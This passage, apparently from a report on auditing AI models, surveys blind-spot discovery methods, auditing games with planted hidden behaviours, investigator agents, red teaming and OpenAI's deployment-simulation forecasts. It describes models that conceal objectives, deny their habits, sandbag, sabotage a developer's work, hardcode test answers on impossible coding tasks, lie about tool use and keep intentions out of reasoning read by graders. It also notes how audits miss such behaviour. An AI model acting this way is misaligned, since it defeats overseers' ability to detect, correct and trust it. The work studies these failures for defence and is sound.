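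In practice, Plumb and colleagues count false discoveries only down to the point in the ranking where the method reaches its discovery rate. If the group of 20 came first, the false discovery rate in this example would be 0. They leave the false discovery rate undefined when the method finds nothing.

The researchers' test framework, SpotCheck, uses computer-drawn images of squares, circles, rectangles and text. Each model learns to tell whether an image contains a square. The researchers planted blind spots by giving the model wrong labels for images with certain combinations of features, such as a large blue square and a striped circle. They built 100 configurations with one to three blind spots each, and checked that the models were about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and almost always wrong inside them. Each method could return up to ten groups.

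Plumb and colleagues then planted blind spots in models trained on real photographs from COCO, a large public collection. In one configuration, a model that detects animals was trained with wrong labels for all zebras and for elephants pictured with people. Of the 90 models trained this way, only 65 learned every intended blind spot, and the researchers used those 65 to compare the methods.

| Method | Source of the vectors | Length after shortening | Discovery rate, drawn images (thresholds 0.8) | False discovery rate, drawn images | Discovery rate, photographs (thresholds 0.5) |
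|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | CLIP | 128 | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Spotlight | Model being tested | Full length | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| PlaneSpot | Model being tested | 2 | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The best method found less than half of the planted blind spots in real photographs, even though the lower thresholds made success easier. A false discovery rate can't be calculated for the photographs, because the models probably also had natural blind spots that nobody had catalogued, and an apparent false discovery might have been one of them.

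Blind spots were harder to find in models that had several, often because the methods merged two blind spots into one group. This matters because earlier tests, including those for Domino, mostly used models with only one. All the methods except Spotlight were also worse at finding narrowly defined blind spots. All the methods, including Spotlight, had trouble when the blind spot depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image.

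These results may overstate how well the methods work. In the SpotCheck tests, Plumb and colleagues tuned each method's settings on 20 extra configurations with known answers, which an auditor of a real system would not have. They also found that two settings with nearly the same average performance differed a lot on narrow and broad blind spots, so a single setting may not find every fault in a model. Blind spots planted with wrong labels may also differ from those that arise naturally.

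It is still unclear which model the vectors should come from. On photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that vectors from the tested model did almost 15 percentage points worse than vectors from an outside model. The gap was much smaller for misleading associations, probably because a model that relies on a misleading cue, such as a chest drain, has to represent it internally. However, PlaneSpot takes its vectors from the tested model and still beat Domino in both of Plumb and colleagues' experiments. The two methods also differ in other ways, and Domino did better on photographs when a model had one broadly defined blind spot. An auditor with access to the model could reasonably run both.

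### What people conclude from the groups

A group of images is useful to a developer only if someone can describe it correctly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues asked 15 computer science students to look at groups of photographs on which an object detector did badly. The groups came from five classes: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot each produced 20 groups, and 20 random selections of the detector's errors served as a baseline. The researchers had planted no faults, so any weaknesses were natural.

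Each student saw up to 20 photographs from each of 12 groups and wrote one hypothesis per group describing where the detector fails, for a total of 180 hypotheses. They also marked the photographs that matched each description. The researchers then looked for other photographs that matched and measured the detector's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if this accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower than for the class as a whole.

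There were enough matching photographs to check 136 hypotheses. The hypotheses were correct 73% of the time for Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

The students' descriptions matched about 13 of the 20 photographs on average for Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups, compared with 9 for the random errors. But a good match did not make a hypothesis more likely to be correct. When at least 15 photographs matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all the hypotheses based on Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups.

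This can happen because the methods look for errors. Suppose a detector finds 90% of zebras that appear with people. A method could collect the 10% the detector misses into a group made up entirely of errors. A user would naturally conclude that the detector can't handle zebras with people, although it handles them well. The students also disagreed about what the groups showed. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups.

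The study was small, and the researchers couldn't find enough matching photographs to check 44 of the hypotheses, which probably described rarer situations. The results therefore provide little evidence about rare blind spots, but they give auditors a reason to treat a description as a guess and check it on new examples before reporting a fault or paying for more training data. JANUS similarly uses its holdout set to filter out chance findings.

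The study also casts doubt on using planted faults alone to rank methods. PlaneSpot found more planted blind spots than Domino, but Domino's groups led users to correct hypotheses more often. The difference in correct hypotheses could be due to chance, so it does not settle which method is better, but it suggests that a developer choosing a tool should consider what users learn from it as well as its discovery rate.

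### Searching along named features

One way to avoid vague groups is to decide beforehand which features to search. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao et al., 2025) starts with a list of features that safety experts consider relevant, such as a pedestrian's age, clothing colour or visibility. CLIP labels every image for each feature, and a search algorithm tries the features singly and in pairs. Every group it returns already has a description, such as "woman wearing a hat".

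CLIP makes labelling mistakes, which can hide a weak group. If some people it labels as wearing hats have no hat, the error rate for "hat" will be an average over two different groups. Let C mean that CLIP answered "hat", and let p and q be the shares of its "hat" and "no hat" answers that are right. If the tested model's errors don't depend on CLIP's, the true error rate for people in hats is

[q × error(C) − (1 − p) × error(not C)] / (p + q − 1)

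Suppose 60% of CLIP's "hat" labels and 99% of its "no hat" labels are right, and the tested model is wrong on 33% of the images labelled "hat" and 4% of those labelled "no hat". The formula gives a true failure rate on images with hats of (0.99 × 0.33 − 0.40 × 0.04) / 0.59, or about 53%, much higher than the 33% an auditor would read straight from CLIP's labels.

Gannamaneni and colleagues tried this on an image classifier that should label each of 202,599 celebrity photographs as showing a person. It was right 94% of the time but often labelled people in hats as objects. For women in hats, the estimated error rate was 38% using CLIP's labels and 61% after the correction, compared with 69% using human labels. The correction was less accurate for some other groups, overestimating the error rate for beardless people in hats by 18 percentage points.

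On the same photographs, the top groups from Domino and Spotlight overlapped little with the five worst groups according to the human labels. Domino's top groups contained 64% of all the classifier's errors, a mixture too broad to guide a repair. This comparison favours a search along listed features, because the researchers used those same features to define the five worst groups. Such a search can't find a weakness tied to an unlisted feature, whereas Domino and Spotlight might. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to suggest possible failure patterns, which could lengthen the list, and a second model to check them against regions of the images.

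Another approach is to make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) uses image classifiers that first predict concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then choose a label based only on those predictions. The method takes the misclassified images, finds the concepts that most affect the classifier's answers, and groups images with similar predictions for those concepts.

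In one test, a classifier had to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The researchers expected it to fail on landbirds photographed over water, but it got about 80% of those right. One group that CB-SLICE found among the errors consisted of landbirds that the classifier had wrongly judged to be medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, so the mistake about size, combined with a lake in the background, led the classifier towards answering "waterbird". A developer who knew only about the background might have collected the wrong photographs to fix the problem.

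Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with known weak groups. For each known group, they checked the ten most typical images in the CB-SLICE group that matched it best. For classifiers whose two stages were trained together, 83% to 100% of those images belonged to the known group, compared with 50% to 86% for the best competing method on each dataset. But the concept lists already included the features that defined the known groups, which gave CB-SLICE a large advantage. To use CB-SLICE, a developer also has to train a special two-stage classifier and supply the concepts.

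### Language models

Errors are harder to group when a model writes text, because a question may have many acceptable answers. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on retesting language-model systems after a change, notes that an earlier method for text, EDisa, handles only classification tasks.

A person can help find these groups by judging which errors belong together. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London. This might be a one-off mistake, or the model might tend to place cold cities too far north. GPT-5 also wrongly answered that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris would go south, and a person could confirm that the two errors are of the same kind. Each judgement helps train a small classifier to recognise the group, and the person next judges the examples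 the classifier is least certain about.

Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise groups of online comments, using internal activity from Llama 3.1 8B to represent the text. For the "disagree" group, which was defined by readers' reactions, their best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with labels for 250 of 12,504 comments. A simpler classifier needed 3,500 labels to reach 81.0%. Groups defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to learn, probably because they share particular words.

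This shows that people can mark out a group with much less labelling. It doesn't show that the method can discover an unknown group, because the groups in the experiment already existed in the data and the researchers told the classifier which one to learn. Accuracy can also overstate how well a classifier identifies a small group, since one that always answered "no" would be right about every comment outside the group.

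Another option is to compare two language models, which doesn't require a list of correct answers. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) measure how well each model predicts the words in existing texts. They represent each word as a vector containing 768 numbers that describe its context, plus the probability each model gave the word. A small neural network then finds recurring patterns in these vectors, and the researchers keep the patterns where one model predicts clearly better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes each pattern, and the researchers correct or discard descriptions that don't fit.

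The experiment used about 80 million words of text and several versions of two open models, Llama 2 and OLMo 2. The larger versions were better at predicting old-fashioned spellings and dialect. The chat version of the smaller Llama model was much worse than the original at predicting text overall, but it did better on 17 of the 26 patterns where the two differed. An average score would have hidden those strengths, and it can hide blind spots in the same way.

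Tjuatja and Neubig also checked whether the patterns appear when the models write freely. They made eight predictions about the larger Llama and OLMo models, for instance that Llama would use more quotation marks and OLMo more commas. Six of the eight held in 500 texts from each model. This shows that the patterns are real, but most of the predictions concerned punctuation and formatting, so it doesn't show that any of the patterns would harm a user. The method also can't reveal a weakness that both models share, because it detects only differences between them. An auditor needs at least grey-box access to use it, since it relies on the models' word probabilities.

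### When the model predicts the wrong thing

A search for groups where a model fails can miss that the model is predicting the wrong thing, as in the earlier example of a hospital that predicts bills to find its sickest patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes such a case in software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients.

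The software predicted what each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. But the health system spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care, so they looked healthier than they were. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the risk scores with separate evidence of health, such as signs of uncontrolled illness. An auditor who doubts a system's target can likewise look for a second measure of what the system is supposed to achieve.

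## Experiments on finding hidden behaviour in language models

Slice discovery methods look for inputs that a model gets wrong, but some faults never show up as wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot subtly favours one country's interests whenever it discusses foreign policy. Each answer may be accurate and well written, so the chatbot could get full marks on a test with an answer key. The bias is visible only across many answers, and perhaps only on certain topics or with certain users. The chatbot may also deny the bias when asked.

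An auditor who finds no hidden behaviour can't easily tell whether the model has none or the search missed it. Researchers address this problem with auditing games, in which they plant a flaw in a model and challenge auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Plumb and colleagues similarly planted blind spots in image classifiers.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do whatever reward models score highly, then ran an auditing game with four teams of people. A reward model imitates human ratings, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. Because the imitation is imperfect, a chatbot that aims for high scores will pick up habits that people don't want. The model in this study, for example, recommended bottled water too often.

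Three of the teams could inspect the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three worked out the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and failed. Among other techniques, the successful teams searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into labelled topics. The game suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams are too few to show how much seeing inside the model helped and how much reading its training data did.

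People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, replaced the teams with an investigator agent, a language model given tools and told to audit another model by itself. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Ten independent runs with a 13% success rate would include at least one correct answer about 75% of the time, but pooling helps only if the correct answer can be identified among the wrong ones.

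The agents, like the human teams, depended on tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data. They may succeed less often on a new problem, because Anthropic developed them on the same game it used to score them.

### AuditBench

Testing tools on a single planted objective can't show which ones work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models with hidden behaviours, all from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The models cover 14 behaviours, some of which appear in most conversations, such as flattering the user. Others need a trigger. One model invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

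Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from example conversations that demonstrate it, and two from invented documents that describe it. In each pair, one model resists questioning moderately well and the other strongly.

The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and can always chat with the model it is investigating, including over several turns and with background instructions of its choice. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model checks the guesses, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right. The researchers tested chat alone and chat plus each of 12 tools in turn, for a total of 13 configurations. Each configuration had 896 runs, with 16 runs per model.

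Six of the tools change how the agent gets text from the model. With prefilling, the agent writes the first few words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. With user sampling, the model writes the next message from the user instead of its own reply. With text completion, it continues raw text outside any conversation. Each technique has a simple version, in which the agent writes every prompt itself, and an assisted version, in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and the agent receives all the results.

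Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates whole conversations. One language model, the auditor, invents a scenario, plays the user, and makes up the responses of any software the tested model tries to use. A separate judge model then scores the transcript for worrying behaviour. For AuditBench, the researchers ran Petri's 106 default scenarios three times on each model and gave the agent the 50 most worrying conversations, with a summary of each.

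The other five tools need white-box access. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. A sparse autoencoder breaks these lists into features with labels such as "AI governance", so an agent may notice a topic that the model's answer doesn't mention. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the model's provisional predictions of the next word. An activation oracle is another language model trained to answer questions about activations in plain English.

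Steering alters the activations instead of reading them. To make an honesty vector v, the researchers run the model on an honest reply and a dishonest one and subtract one set of activations from the other. Then, while the model writes a new reply, they change the activations h at one layer to

h + 0.75v

which should push it towards honesty. The agent sees the steered and the normal reply side by side. A second steering tool builds its vector from prefilled replies.

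| Tool added to chat | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri with its default scenarios | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Assisted text completion was the best tool because of its results on the models that learned from documents, where it succeeded in 86.6% of runs when resistance was moderate and 82.6% when it was strong. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models that learned from demonstrations. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may simply reproduce them when asked to continue a text, which would explain the difference. A real model that has developed an unwanted behaviour will not usually have been trained on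 thousands of documents describing it, so the 31% is probably a better guide to an ordinary audit.

The white-box tools helped slightly in some conditions and hurt in others. On document-trained models with moderate resistance, their average success rate was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On demonstration-trained models with moderate resistance, they made almost no difference. On the strongly resistant models, they did nearly four points worse than chat. On the hardest group, which learned from demonstrations and strongly resisted questioning, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

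Some tools had much larger effects on particular behaviours than on average. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, whose labels pointed it towards AI policy. Assisted text completion, which doesn't need white-box access, succeeded in 15 runs. No white-box tool helped with the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers, but assisted user sampling worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the moderately resistant versions. The models wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up this clue.

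Petri also did better on some faults than its average suggests. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri, the agent found that a model habitually agreed with users who were wrong, compared with 17 runs with chat alone. But it recognised a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with Petri, compared with 60 with chat alone. Petri's default scenarios mostly give the model a chance to commit high-stakes sabotage, so they are a poor way to look for other faults.

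The 35.5% for chat alone in AuditBench is closer to what an outside auditor could expect from an ordinary commercial service, since many services don't let customers prefill replies or have the model write the user's messages. An auditor with only black-box access would have to negotiate for those abilities too, so AuditBench contradicts Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access less than it first appears to.

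Small differences between tools mean little, because each tool's 896 runs cover only 14 behaviours. A different 14 could easily reverse a gap of four or five points. The researchers also tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models and included those 12 in the results.

### When the agent has the evidence and misses the answer

A tool can produce good evidence without making the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". To measure it, they scored the tools' raw outputs without the agent. They asked a language model that knew the planted behaviour whether each output pointed towards it. Some tools that did well on this test gave the agent little or no help.

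In two-thirds of the runs that offered simple text completion, the agent never tried it. This largely explains why the assisted versions did much better, since they produce a batch of varied prompts from a single request. When the agent used prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own as agents that had only chat, and half of the agents with summaries used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those confessions.

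The agent could also have the evidence in front of it and fail to see what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the test cases and did nothing else. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. Recognising evidence is much easier for a judge who knows the answer than for an investigator who could explain the same clue in many ways. A demonstration in which a researcher points to the telling feature afterwards is therefore weak evidence that an auditor would have noticed it.

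A more capable investigator might close some of this gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. Their investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small, cheap model even when they ran the experiment.

### Newer tools and tests

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small add-on that makes a model describe the behaviours it has learned. The paper reports that the add-on outperformed every other black-box and white-box tool when used with AuditBench's own investigator agent. The add-on learns from other models with planted behaviours, so it is unclear how well it works beyond them. *WaXup* (2026) found that a standard version trained on 520 such models quickly began to memorise them, and proposes a way to reduce this memorisation.

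Another new tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that agents with this tool beat the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted flaws closer to ones that could harm patients. They trained 163 versions of a small Llama model to give biased answers to medical questions. Some diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis because the patient was a woman, some chose aggressive treatment because the patient was young, and some chose a low dose because the patient was Asian. An investigator agent found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three white-box tools helped the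 agent find the racial bias, but steering made the agent worse at finding the age bias.

When the agent could only chat with the models, it did best on those that mentioned the patient's race, sex or age when they wrote out their reasoning (the correlation was 0.79). An auditor who reads a model's reasoning may therefore catch the biases the model writes down and miss the others. The agent also started with ten answers affected by the bias, an advantage that a hospital's auditor would lack.

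In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test whether models would cheat on impossible coding tasks, and varied what they gave the auditor model to read. Cheating was scored from 1 to 10. When the auditor could consult a real software project for inspiration, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pairing of auditor and tested model. When it could read the tested model's past attempts at similar tasks, the score rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

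Along with the past attempts, the auditor had received a short summary of the benchmark they came from. The summary alone produced most of the rise, probably because it gave the auditor ideas for tempting the model to cheat. These results are averages of about 20 runs each, and neither kind of extra material had a consistent effect on the two other behaviours in the study. Still, the tested models were the same throughout, so a low Petri score can mean that the auditor wrote a weak scenario. A developer who compares two models with Petri should at least keep the auditor and its instructions fixed.

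### From planted flaws to natural ones

Planted flaws could be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually add them at the end, with brief training on one subject, which can leave obvious traces. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

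Activation oracles identified the quirk 41% of the time on average, but 11% of the time when the researchers had worked it into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise. The ranking of the other methods changed from one quirk to the next. The tools did best when they could compare the model with a copy from before the quirk was added, which auditors of commercial models often don't have. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger ones, but a tool's score on one set of planted flaws can't be taken as its general success rate.

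Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on natural behaviour in *Would this change your answer?*. They collected odd behaviours that nobody had planted in the models. For example, they showed Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a short piece of code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". The model gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names were causing the mistake.

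They then tested whether white-box tools help predict such results. Language models acting as predictors read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors had only this text, while others could also use sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or natural language autoencoders. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two tested models, and this was true of predictors from three companies. A night of automated tuning by Claude Fable 5 didn't change the result.

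Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this is because a planted quirk often shows up in the activations as something absent from the conversation, such as a secret word, while the cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. The tools tended to report both the cause and the behaviour, but not the causal link between them. The natural language autoencoder's output stated that link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour.

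This result is a strong reason not to assume that gains on planted flaws will carry over, but it concerns a different task. The predictors had to explain a behaviour that someone had already noticed, whereas an auditor has to notice it first. The experiment also excluded steering and other tools that alter activations, because using them would be too close to running the test itself.

Investigator agents did well in another part of the same study. An agent read batches of replies to real users' prompts and picked out unexpected behaviour. For each case, it ran 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt to find the cause. A full investigation cost one or two dollars and needed only black-box access. The agent produced thousands of explanations, each backed by measured changes in behaviour. Nobody knows how many natural faults it missed, whereas researchers can count the misses when they plant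 the flaws themselves.

AuditBench also reports a fault that nobody had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model check 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for other odd behaviour. In about a fifth of them, the audited model had continued past its answer and invented the user's next message. A mistake in part of the training data caused this. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. In the worst model, the share of replies flagged for this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. This was a true blind spot, but a fault in two-thirds of a model's replies is much easier to notice than most of what an auditor hopes to catch.

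Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained to deny their behaviour, whereas a chatbot that picked up a habit by accident may describe it when asked. The success rates therefore can't be adjusted up or down by any known amount to predict how an audit of a real model would go.

### Lenient scoring and false alarms

Allowing ten guesses is generous, because an auditor who had seen AuditBench's list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and be right 71% of the time without examining the model. The agent didn't have the list, so its 58% reflects real investigation, but the comparison shows how much the test depends on keeping the list secret. The list is now public, and future investigators may have seen it in training.

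In a real audit, a developer who receives ten suspicions about a model has to check each of them, and at most a few will be true. AuditBench doesn't account for the time spent checking wrong guesses. It also can't measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that has none, because all 56 of its models have a planted flaw.

The rate of false alarms matters most when real faults are uncommon. Let b be the share of models with a hidden fault, d the chance that an audit detects one, and f the chance that it flags a sound model. Then

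share of flagged models that are really at fault = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose one model in 20 has a hidden fault and the audit detects 58% of them. If the audit also flags 30% of sound models, only about 9% of the models it flags will be faulty. If it flags 1% of sound models, 75% of the flagged models will be faulty. These false-alarm rates are invented, because nobody has measured the true rate on a large number of sound models.

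Two small games included sound models, with very different results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors judged which of five models were concealing their abilities. The auditors classified one of the five correctly and wrongly accused all three sound models. When they could also retrain the models, they classified two correctly.

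The auditor in the other game had an easier task. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, but did not train them to hide it. They also included two benign versions. Anthropic's in-house version of Petri ran about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman then had two hours to study the results, as he does in the company's real audits. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

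The automated report alone identified only the most blatant of the three sabotaging models. Petri had also detected sabotage by the other two, and its notes on individual conversations nearly always recorded it, but that evidence was lost when the system averaged the scores and summarised thousands of transcripts. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

The task was harder than it would normally be because the sound models misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases. Treutlein and colleagues note that average scores alone would have distinguished all three saboteurs from a released model. But the two sound models also scored well above the released model, so an auditor relying on that comparison would have accused all five.

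## Forecasts made before release and checked afterwards

Before releasing a model, developers can forecast how often it will misbehave, for instance that it will lie about its tools in 200 of every 100,000 replies, and then check the forecast against a count from real use. Unlike researchers who plant a flaw in a model, developers don't know the right answer in advance, but they also don't have to argue about whether an artificial flaw resembles a natural one. The count comes too late to help the first users, though, and is mainly useful for judging how far to trust the next forecast.

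### Why red teaming gives no failure rate

In most safety testing before release, including red teaming, testers look for ways to make a system misbehave but don't try to predict how common the failures will be. A chemist on a red team might pretend to be a teacher, ask a chatbot how to make a poison, and judge whether the answer would work. An automated red team uses one language model to write the attacks and another to grade the replies, much as Petri does. It can make thousands of attempts, but it will miss a dangerous answer that the grader marks as safe.

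Red teams find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or file that an AI agent reads. Each success proves that a failure is possible and gives engineers an example to work on. It doesn't show how often users will meet the failure, because the red team chose the prompts. Suppose only one jailbreak works on a chatbot, and it works half the time. A tester who tries only that jailbreak records a failure rate of 50%. If one user in 100,000 tries it, the failure rate in use is one in 200,000, though it could rise if someone posts the jailbreak online.

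OpenAI's data show that a model's failure rate on hard test prompts can differ widely from its rate in ordinary use. The company's Challenging Prompts test set consists of real users' prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of the prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In ordinary use, violations involving sexual content were more common, at 110 per 100,000 replies compared with 14 for violence. On extremism, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both had perfect scores on the test set, but the violation rate in ordinary use was more than five times as high for GPT-5.4 as for GPT-5.2.

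### Replaying past conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested deployment simulation at OpenAI. This method replays past conversations with a new model before its release. Suppose a user asked ChatGPT in January to look up a train time. The researchers remove names and account details, keep the conversation up to the user's request, and delete the original reply and everything after it. The new model then writes its own reply.

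The new model replies to a random sample of requests, so common requests turn up often and rare ones seldom, as they would in use. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. For each kind on the list, a language model with fixed instructions then grades every reply, and the share it flags becomes the forecast. After release, the same grader uses the same instructions on a sample of the new model's real replies.

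Williams and colleagues measure the error of a forecast as a ratio, always dividing the larger rate by the smaller:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

If the actual rate is 10 cases per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 5 and 20 are equally wrong, because each is off by a factor of 2.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations that people had with four versions of ChatGPT's model (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, all in their "Thinking" form) between August 2025 and March 2026. The first set of old conversations came from GPT-5, which left three releases to forecast. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to falsely claiming to have finished a task. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data, and left out business accounts and any chat with an attached file.

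### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of 1.5. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
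| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because the rate tripled and the simulation predicted almost exactly that. For the last three rows, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate. Across all 20 kinds, the simulation came closer than that assumption in 11, but its average score was no better.

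The simulation did better where behaviour changed a lot. Among kinds of banned content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, it correctly predicted a rise or a fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). Challenging Prompts was right in 7 (54%). Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where every model had scored perfectly, so the test could not detect any change. With only 13 cases, the 95% interval for the simulation's accuracy runs from about 64% to almost 100%. The researchers also picked out the large changes after seeing the results, whereas a developer reading a forecast before release doesn't know which rates will change a lot.

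Only one set of these predictions was strictly made before a release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective. The team registered predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model came out, but they were not significantly better than either the old model's rates or estimates from Challenging Prompts. The team then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, when the model was already in use, though nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The final version did beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected errors in the inputs after seeing the outcomes, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating that result as confirmatory. OpenAI will need to repeat the exercise on more releases, with the method frozen beforehand, to show that it works as well as the median suggests.

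Because the same grader scores the forecast and the outcome, the two can agree while both are wrong. A grader that misses half of a model's lies will miss about half in both the simulation and real use, and the forecast will look accurate. For misbehaviour such as lying, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning, so it could miss the misbehaviour in both settings if the model has learned to keep its intentions out of that reasoning.

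### The calculator

The automated audit is supposed to find faults that no one has thought to list, and there has been one chance to test whether it does. After releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI noticed that the model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. When the researchers later simulated that release, the audit found this "calculator hacking". If OpenAI had run the simulation before release, it would probably have known about the fault before users encountered it. This is encouraging, but one fairly common fault is little evidence of how many others the audit would miss.

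The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking, and was 21 times too low. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer requests from its own period of use. Because the model and the mix of requests were then the same, any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors did. The team had been generating replies with different software from the one that runs ChatGPT, and has since changed that. They calculate that without such mismatches, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

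### What a replay leaves out

A replay can find only failures that appear in its sample. OpenAI says the method is practical for failures that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI says red teaming is still necessary for failures this rare. If a single answer could help someone make a weapon, a developer should want to know that the model can produce it, however rarely.

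Old conversations also reflect what people asked of the old model. If a new model can book flights, users will start asking it to, and no stored conversation will show what happens next. The rates drift even without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. They now think it better to sample only the most recent conversations. The replay also stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user would respond. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

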